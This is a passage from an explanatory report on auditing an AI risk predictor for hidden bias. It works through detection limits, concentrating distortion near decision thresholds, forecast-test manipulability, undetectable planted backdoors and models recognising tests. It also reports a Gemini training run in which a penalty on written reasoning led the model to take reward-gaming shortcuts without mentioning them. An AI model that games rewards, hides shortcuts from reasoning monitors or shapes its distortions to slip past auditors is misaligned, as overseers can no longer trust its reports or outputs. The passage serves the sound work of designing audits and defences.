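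Bash and colleagues attribute both laws to the way evidence accumulates. In the auditor's case, if the errors are normally distributed, each distorted answer adds δ²/(2σ²) on average to the log likelihood ratio between "distorted" and "neutral". Halving the distortion therefore quarters the evidence per answer. At the limit above, the total is about 3.1 for any n, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22.

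The warden's task is harder than the auditor's in one respect, because the sender and receiver share a secret code that makes the signal look like extra noise. The warden can therefore only test whether the channel is noisier than it should be. An auditor who can't work out the stakes signs is also limited to this test. With a million exact references and a noise level of five points, that auditor could miss shifts of up to about 0.3 points per answer, enough to change about 3,000 decisions. Even detecting a shift of that size would require knowing the normal noise level to within about 0.2%.

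The square-root law can fail if the warden doesn't know how noisy the channel should be. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists this among several conditions under which the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. An auditor has the same problem if the reference may be biased by a tenth of a percentage point in an unknown direction. A distortion of that size could then go undetected however many answers the auditor checked, changing about 1,000 decisions in every million. Stakes reversal avoids this problem because it needs no reference.

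The auditor can also lower the limit by removing predictable errors. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyses a warden who first subtracts every part of the signal that public information can explain. The amount that can be hidden then depends on the remaining noise. Suppose the predictor's five points of noise include predictable errors, such as the overstatement for refrigerated cargo, with a standard deviation of four points. Subtracting them leaves three points of noise, since 3² + 4² = 5², and cuts the total distortion that can stay hidden by 40%.

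Ahmadi and colleagues also find that the most distortion can go undetected where the remaining noise is largest. If errors on batteries are twice as noisy as errors on paint, even the best test of the combined errors can miss four times as much distortion per battery shipment as per paint shipment. Better reference answers for batteries therefore help the auditor more than better ones for paint.

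### Checking where decisions are close

Most of an evenly spread distortion has no effect on decisions, because it moves hundreds of thousands of estimates that are far from the 30% threshold. The auditor also has to consider a distortion confined to estimates near the threshold, which could change far more decisions for the same total shift.

Suppose the predictor moves only the estimates that are within a distance w of the threshold on the side that hurts A, and moves each just far enough to cross. There are n × w such estimates, and the average move is w/2, so the total shift is n × w²/2. Setting this equal to the hidden total of 124 gives

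w = √(2 × 124/1,000,000) = 0.0157

About 15,700 decisions would change, more than 120 times as many as with the even distortion, but T computed over all one million answers would be no more likely to detect the distortion.

However, a test of the narrow range would easily detect this distortion. The 15,700 estimates moved by 0.79 points on average, and the standard error for that many is 0.04 points, so their T is about 20 standard errors from zero. The auditor can't tell which estimates moved, but could test all of the roughly 31,500 answers that end up within 1.6 points of the threshold. Half of those never moved, which reduces T to 14 standard errors from zero.

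Checking only answers near the threshold gives just as large a gain when references are scarce. With 10,000 references spread at random over the million shipments, the expected T is a quarter of a standard error. Drawing all 10,000 from answers within 1.6 points of the threshold raises it to nearly eight standard errors.

In this example the auditor might not need references. Nearly all of A's close estimates would be just under 30% and nearly all of B's just over it. Without distortion, each supplier's close estimates should fall about evenly on either side of 30%.

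Choosing questions by the predictor's answers can cause a false alarm, though. If most shipments are fairly safe, an estimate near 30% is more likely to be too high than too low, because more shipments have correct probabilities below 30% than above it. If A's and B's goods differ in risk, this effect will differ between them. Choosing questions by their reference answers is safer, but the noise means the auditor has to use a wider range. The 100,000 shipments with references within five points of the threshold would include about two-thirds of the estimates that moved, and T would be about five standard errors from zero.

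The auditor also has to know which thresholds matter. An insurer might buy the same estimates and refuse cover above 45%, and a test around 30% would not detect distortion there. It therefore makes sense to concentrate most of the references around known thresholds and spread the rest over the whole range.

### Rare, large distortions

A distortion could also move a few answers a long way and leave the rest unchanged. If 32 answers in a million each move by 13 points, T rises by 0.0004 points, less than a tenth of its standard error. Testing near the threshold may not help either, because an answer that moves that far can start well outside the narrow range.

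*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) examines when any test could detect such a pattern. The setting is n measurements with normally distributed noise, a few of which are shifted upward by the same amount. For the auditor, each measurement is s × error. The parameter β, between 1/2 and 1, measures how rare the shifts are, and r measures how large they are.

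- number of shifted answers = n^(1 − β)
- size of each shift = σ × √(2r × ln n)

There is a detection boundary between patterns that a test can find and patterns that no test can. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), Yuri Ingster derived it first and Jin later found it independently. The boundary is at

- r = β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is above 3/4

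As n grows, the best test makes almost no mistakes above the boundary. Below it, no test does better than guessing. For a million answers and a noise level of five points, the formula gives:

| Shifted answers | Shift at the boundary, in noise levels | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 18 |

The shifts are hard to find because noise produces many errors of the same size. Among a million answers from a neutral predictor, about 4,300 would have errors of at least 2.6 noise levels in A's favour, so another 32 would not stand out.

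Donoho and Jin recommend a test called higher criticism, based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. He gave the example of a psychologist who finds 11 of 250 tests significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels. At each level, it counts the results beyond the cutoff, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the count. The largest value is the test statistic. The test works everywhere above the boundary, even if the auditor doesn't know in advance how many answers are distorted or by how much.

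Shifted answers are usually easiest to detect by counting errors much larger than the shift. Suppose the auditor checks a million answers and counts errors of more than 4.5 noise levels in A's favour. Noise alone would produce about 3.4 of them. Shifting 32 answers by 3.5 noise levels would add about five more, which the auditor would probably notice. A shift of only 2.6 would add about one, which nobody would notice. The boundary applies as n grows without limit, so with a million answers the practical limit is somewhat higher than the table suggests.

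According to this theory, looking only at the largest error works as well as higher criticism when about 32 or fewer answers have shifted, but it can work much worse when more have. These figures all assume that the auditor has checked all one million answers. If the auditor checked only 10,000 at random, a pattern of about 1,000 distorted answers in the million, each off by 11 points, would be at the detection boundary.

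The errors of real networks may not follow a normal distribution. Hülskamp and colleagues found that their networks' remaining errors occurred on a small share of inputs, so large errors could be far more common than the normal curve predicts. An auditor who relied on that curve would get many false alarms. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes versions of the theory for other distributions, but the auditor still has to know which distribution the errors follow.

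If a coin toss set the stakes for each question, the auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the number of large errors that help A with the number that hurt it. A predictor that ignores the stakes is equally likely to make either kind. The probability that at least 30 of its 35 largest errors help A is therefore about one in 90,000, whatever the distribution of the errors.

### When one answer decides the outcome

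A single distorted answer could be enough to cause serious harm, for instance if a guardrail releases instructions for making a toxin. An auditor who checks 10,000 of a million answers at random has a 1% chance of including that one, and would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance.

A 1% sample has a 27% chance of including at least one of 32 distorted answers, and a 63% chance of including at least one of 100. But a distorted answer in the sample must also be recognisable. With a noise level of five points, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 43 errors of at least 13 points in A's favour by luck, so one more would not be evidence of distortion, whereas an error of 40 points would be obvious.

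For distortions that are obvious when checked, the 3/n rule says that if n checks find none, the distortion rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean checks, up to about 300 answers in a million could still be distorted. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that such limits assume independent trials from the conditions in which people will use the system.

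An auditor learns more from the size of each error than from a list of passes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each request, they estimate the probability that a language model will respond harmfully, even if it didn't in the test. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. From 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

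The carrier's auditor could do the same with errors. If the largest error in A's favour is usually about 12 points in 100 answers, 16 in 1,000 and 19 in 10,000, the largest in a million should be about 24. A guardrail that would fail with an error of 24 points then needs attention, even though nobody has seen an error that large. But the forecast assumes that answers outside the sample follow the same pattern. Jones and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to which requests are in the test. A distortion confined to a few decisive questions would probably not show up in the trend.

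### Why accuracy leaves less room

All these limits depend on the noise level, so a more accurate predictor can hide less. With exact references for a million answers:

| Noise level, in points | Decisions changed by an even distortion | Decisions changed by a distortion near the threshold | Shift at the boundary for 32 answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 124 | 15,700 | 13 |
| 1 | 25 | 7,000 | 2.6 |
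| 0.2 | 5 | 3,100 | 0.5 |

The third column assumes that the auditor tests only the overall average. Its values shrink more slowly than those in the other columns because the number of changed decisions depends on the square root of the hidden total. But a test of the narrow range becomes more sensitive as the noise falls. At a noise level of 0.2 points, the distortion would be about 44 standard errors in that test instead of 20.

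The auditor gets these benefits only if the reference answers improve too. If the predictor's noise falls from five points to one but the reference answers have errors of four points, the combined noise is still about 4.1 points. As predictors become more accurate than any available reference answer, the auditor will have to rely more on reversed pairs.

An accurate predictor also lets a guardrail tolerate some distortion. Bengio and colleagues recommend leaving a margin based on the predictor's known error. Suppose 99.9% of answers are within two percentage points of the correct probability, and the guardrail should block any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. If it blocks every action with a predicted chance of 8% or more, an action above 10% can get through only if the predictor's answer is among the 0.1% with larger errors. A distortion within the margin could still determine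 which borderline actions the guardrail blocks, and the lower threshold would also block more actions that are harmless.

The remaining 0.1% could still matter a great deal, because it amounts to 1,000 answers in a million and the margin doesn't limit how wrong they are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare questions on which the predictor is overconfident. These errors would barely change the average. If 32 answers in a million are each off by 50 points, they add only 0.0016 points to the average error.

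### Harms that need one error or many

A harm that requires many errors gives the auditor many chances to find one. In the example of the mental-health chatbot, the guardrail has to wrongly approve 10,000 risky turns. If those turns were among a million answers and the auditor checked 1% at random, the sample would include about 100 of them.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much testing a harm with several steps requires. They consider an AI agent that has to pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, and an evaluator who tests each milestone separately and sees no successes. In the guardrail's case, a milestone could be a wrong approval, and one correct refusal would send the plan back to the beginning. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm over 1,000 attempts is at most 1%, the evaluator needs:

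| Wrong approvals needed in a row | Clean tests needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 950 |
| 4 | 52 |

The numbers fall so quickly because the probabilities multiply. If the harm requires one wrong approval, the probability of that error must be below about one in 100,000. If it requires four in a row, each can have a probability of almost 6%, since 0.056⁴ is also about one in 100,000.

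One important assumption is that a refusal undoes all progress. Under this assumption, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can use ten clean tests for each of four milestones to certify, with 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the plan keeps its progress after a refusal, they can certify that risk for only ten attempts with the same tests.

The second assumption is that the chance of an error stays below the tested level whatever has happened before. A shared cause can break it, just as one undermined the calculation for the chatbot. If some feature of the setting makes the guardrail approve everything in 1% of deployments, the chance of two wrong approvals in a row is 1%, not 0.01%. The evaluator would have to test many deployments to find that feature. A flaw that is always present is easier to find, because any answer it affects can reveal it.

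Some harms need only one error. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not cover isolated accidental mistakes, and a random audit would probably miss the one answer that mattered. Adding random checks raises the chance of catching it only in proportion to their number.

Sorting the questions by stakes helps much more. If 5,000 of the million questions concern toxins, explosives or other cargo that could cause a disaster by itself, the auditor can check all of them and still have half of a 10,000-question budget for the rest. The chance of checking the decisive answer then rises from 1% to 100%, as long as the auditor put its question in the high-stakes group. If nobody recognised the question's danger, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

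## Whether a predictor can be built to pass any test

The detection limits so far assume that the predictor hasn't adapted to the test. Economists and statisticians have found that, under broad conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still pass if they know exactly how the tester will judge the forecasts.

### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a forecaster states the probability of rain every morning, and a tester later checks whether the forecasts were calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat this as a game against an opponent called Nature, which picks the weather and may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast. If the forecaster never randomises, Nature can make the forecasts miscalibrated by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. For example, it would then rain on every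 day with a forecast of 30%, instead of on about 30% of those days.

A forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever Nature does. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof. They measure calibration by taking the squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain after it, then averaging these over all the days. The argument, with numbers added, goes as follows:

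1. Allow only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value. Rounding moves a forecast by at most five points, so over many days the score would be at most 0.05², or 0.0025, plus a little sampling noise.
3. The minimax theorem applies to games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If both players may randomise, neither does better by seeing the other's plan first.
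4. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does just as well, on average, without knowing Nature's plan.

The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but simple ones exist. For each permitted value, the forecaster keeps a record of how often it has rained after that forecast. It can't have rained less than 0% of the time or more than 100%, so unless some value is already about right, it must have rained too often after one value and too seldom after the next one up. The forecaster picks between these two at random. Rain would worsen the record at the lower value but improve it at the higher one, and a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, and Nature can't exploit the choice because it doesn't know which value will come up.

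Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the calibration error of such strategies can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, and that no faster rate is possible in general.

Splitting the record into groups does not solve the problem. If suppliers A and B took turns to ship, drawing a separate calibration curve for each would amount to checking the odd and even shipments separately. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem that covers this and any other rule for choosing which forecasts to check, as long as a computer program could apply the rule to the record so far. A single random strategy eventually passes all these checks at once, though it may take a very long time.

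### Any test that accepts the truth

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, shows that the problem extends well beyond calibration. Suppose a test decides after a fixed number of days, and anyone who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing has a random strategy that also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be.

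The proof uses the same game, except that the forecaster wins by passing. If Nature revealed its odds first, the forecaster could repeat them, and the test would have to accept them because they are true. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without seeing the odds.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends the result to testers who can collect data forever. The only requirement is that the test base any rejection on the forecasts and events up to that point. Shmaya proves a version for practically any test of a single sequence of forecasts and events, including tests that need not give a result in finite time.

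One of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples is easy to try at the carrier. The test compares the average estimate with the share of crates that turn out to be harmful. A predictor with no information about the crates returns 50% for the first one. After that, it returns 0% whenever its past estimates add up to more than the number of harmful crates so far, and 100% whenever they add up to less. The two totals therefore always differ by exactly 0.5. After 100 crates, the average estimate is half a percentage point from the true frequency, even though every estimate after the first was an absurd 0% or 100%.

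A tester can avoid the theorem by demanding a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every day under every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, which accepts the true theory and which an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. But Foster and Vohra warn that tests like this can take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster. Asking for forecasts only a fixed number of days ahead isn't enough, because the 2008 theorem still applies. It may also apply when an auditor asks a predictor hypothetical questions but can check the answers only against actual events.

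### Comparing forecasters

Comparing competing forecasters is a more practical remedy. Suppose the crates alternate between a 10% and a 90% chance of harm. An informed forecaster gives those probabilities, and an ignorant one gives 50% every time. Both are calibrated. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the other one makes. When the informed forecaster gives 90%, harm follows 90% of the time, so the ignorant forecaster's 50% is clearly wrong. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster always passes this test, while ignorant ones fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

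Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simpler test can tell which of two forecasters is informed within a fixed time. The tester compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the outcomes that occurred. In the example, each crate multiplies the odds in favour of the informed forecaster by 1.8 if the likelier result occurs and by 0.2 if it doesn't. After 20 crates, the odds are typically around 1,600 to one. The test may not separate two forecasters who give almost the same probabilities, but then it hardly matters which one the carrier uses.

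The squared error, also called the Brier score, works for similar reasons. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend it over calibration for identifying expertise because it also rewards a forecaster for sorting risky cases from safe ones. In the example, the informed forecaster would average 0.09 and the ignorant one 0.25. But 0.25 is the best possible average for tosses of a fair coin. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the events are can therefore use the score to rank forecasters, but not to pass or fail one alone.

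These comparisons require an informed forecaster. Foster and Vohra cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that when no forecaster knows the truth, several can each pass a test designed to identify the one who does. A modified test by Feinberg and Stewart can prevent this, but some informed forecasters fail it. The ignorant forecaster also must not know the rival's method, or the rival becomes part of a known test and the earlier theorems apply again. The carrier's auditor should therefore keep a rival model's method secret.

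### Tests that are too hard to cheat

The theorems show that a strategy exists, but carrying it out may take an impossible amount of computing. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) presents a test that runs quickly, but that a predictor without knowledge of the future can reliably pass only if it can solve very hard computational problems.

One version in the 2006 draft by Fortnow and Vohra uses factoring, the problem of finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The tester reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a number followed by a list of possible factors. The forecaster fails only if the list is right and the forecaster gave it a probability of less than, say, 1% once the number was known.

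A forecaster who states the true probabilities rarely fails the test, because events with a true probability below 1% happen less than 1% of the time. But the outcomes could be any number followed by its correct factors, so a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities would have to give the correct factors of every number at least a 1% chance to be safe. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing a few hundred lists of factors at random from the forecasts and multiplying out each list to check it. No known method can factor sufficiently large numbers in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so this strategy isn't practical.

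The draft also has a version that requires the forecaster to solve even harder problems. More generally, it shows that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, some test needing only moderately more time will catch every ignorant forecaster within that limit.

This gives little protection to the tests people use. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found a fast cheating strategy for each of the calibration tests it considers. A real port also doesn't produce shipments that encode the factors of large numbers. A simple test therefore gives an auditor weak evidence about a predictor with far more computing power than the test.

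### What a tester with more information can do

The theorems concern forecasters with no knowledge of the events they forecast, while the carrier's auditor is looking for a predictor whose errors favour an outcome. The two problems overlap because a predictor that can pass a test without any such knowledge could also pass it while slanting its estimates. But the theorems assume that the tester sees only one forecast for each event and can compare it only with the outcome.

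Reference answers remove that restriction. In the earlier example, the predictor that returned 10% for all of B's shipments was perfectly calibrated, but reference answers would show that it was off by six percentage points on every shipment. No random strategy can hide such errors, because the predictor would have to distinguish the safe shipments from the risky ones to return about 4% for the former and 16% for the latter.

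Even an imperfect reference can help. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) considers a tester who starts with a prior over the possible processes and updates it as events come in. Under general conditions, the tester expects a likelihood test to separate informed from ignorant forecasters with high probability. The test can reject an informed forecaster when the tester also learns the true probabilities quickly, but this matters little because the tester then has less need for the forecaster.

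Reversing the stakes is a stronger test because the auditor can compare two answers about the same crate without waiting for the result. A predictor that ignores the stakes will pass, and if a predictor passes every possible reversed pair, its answers don't depend on who gets the credit, which is what the auditor wanted to establish. A pass can mislead only if the predictor behaves differently outside the test. The manipulability theorems show why the auditor should not replace stakes reversal with a long record of forecasts and results, but they don't show that stakes reversal is futile.

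### Planted behaviour and accidental behaviour

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test of its answers will find. This limit on testing is stronger than the one set by the square-root law, which more data can reduce. It is related to how hard it is to search for a favoured outcome that nobody has named.

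Planting such behaviour takes a person who wants to hide it and knows how. Ordinary training involves no such person, and nothing in it obviously leads a network to develop behaviour that is as hard to find as a good encryption key. The distortions training is likely to produce come from sources such as gaps in the data or habits copied from text. They usually affect whole families of related questions, so a tester has a reasonable chance of finding them. An inner optimizer would be harder to find if it recognised tests, but there is no proof that training must produce one or that every test would miss it.

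To detect planted behaviour, the auditor should examine the training process as well as the answers. The auditor can record who was able to change the data, the code and the weights, and ask a second team to repeat the training on its own machines. The two copies will disagree on some questions even without tampering, but if only the first copy favours A, someone may have tampered with it. If someone slanted the training data, both copies will probably favour A, so the data need a separate check.

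### When developers use the test themselves

Developers can end up with a distorted predictor that passes the test even if no one intends to cheat. The test with 155 exact reference answers and a noise level of five points detects a one-point distortion 80% of the time, so a predictor with that distortion passes 20% of the time. If the developers train ten such predictors, there is about an 89% chance that at least one will pass, and they can keep that one. If it were tested on 155 new questions, the test would again have an 80% chance of detecting the distortion. An auditor therefore needs either to know how many predictors the developers tried or to repeat the test with new questions.

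Using new questions of the same kind doesn't remove the problem completely. Suppose that out of 1,000 predictors, 100 have a distortion that the test can detect and ten have one that appears only when the stakes are real. Two rounds of testing, each with new questions, would leave about four of the first group and nine of the second. The share of distorted predictors would fall from 11% to about 1.6%, so the selection would be worthwhile. But the test can't detect most of the remaining distortions, so a third round would reduce the share much less than the first did.

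Training on the test can do more damage because it changes the predictor directly. If developers penalised differences between reversed pairs, the predictor might learn to ignore the stakes everywhere, or only when the question states a rule about freight credits. In the second case, it would still favour A when it inferred the stakes from a crate's destination, but the penalty would fall by the same amount. Penalising only errors that help A would be worse still, since the predictor could reduce the penalty by favouring B.

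Something similar happened at Google, in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts (a form of reward gaming) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Over the course of training:

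| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts, then the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

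In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since shortcuts can also become more common in ordinary training. LawZero's design has a component that writes out reasoning, and the same risk would arise if developers trained that component to stop mentioning who benefits from an answer.

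### Held-out tests and ordinary use

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody has trained them on it. The auditor can hold some tests back and check the predictor in ordinary use.

The theory supports holding tests back. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single random strategy guarantees a reasonable chance of passing whichever test is used, among tests that accept the truth at least half the time. For that guarantee, an ignorant forecaster has to know the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several. Keeping the choice secret is therefore not enough if the auditor always draws at random from the same ten published designs. New designs should keep appearing, preferably from people who don't work for the developers. The auditor should write them after the developers have fixed the predictor's weights, and treat a design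 as public once the developers have seen its results.

A predictor may still recognise a held-out test. The auditor can reduce this risk by taking questions from the carrier's real traffic and checking the answers afterwards, when the predictor can no longer change them. Stakes reversal is harder to disguise, because a reversed freight rule that appeared only in audits would reveal the test. The carrier could instead toss a coin for every real shipment to decide which rule applies, and the auditor could then apply the randomisation test to live answers. The drawback is that on about half the carrier's shipments, a supplier would earn free freight by sending a crate that looked dangerous.
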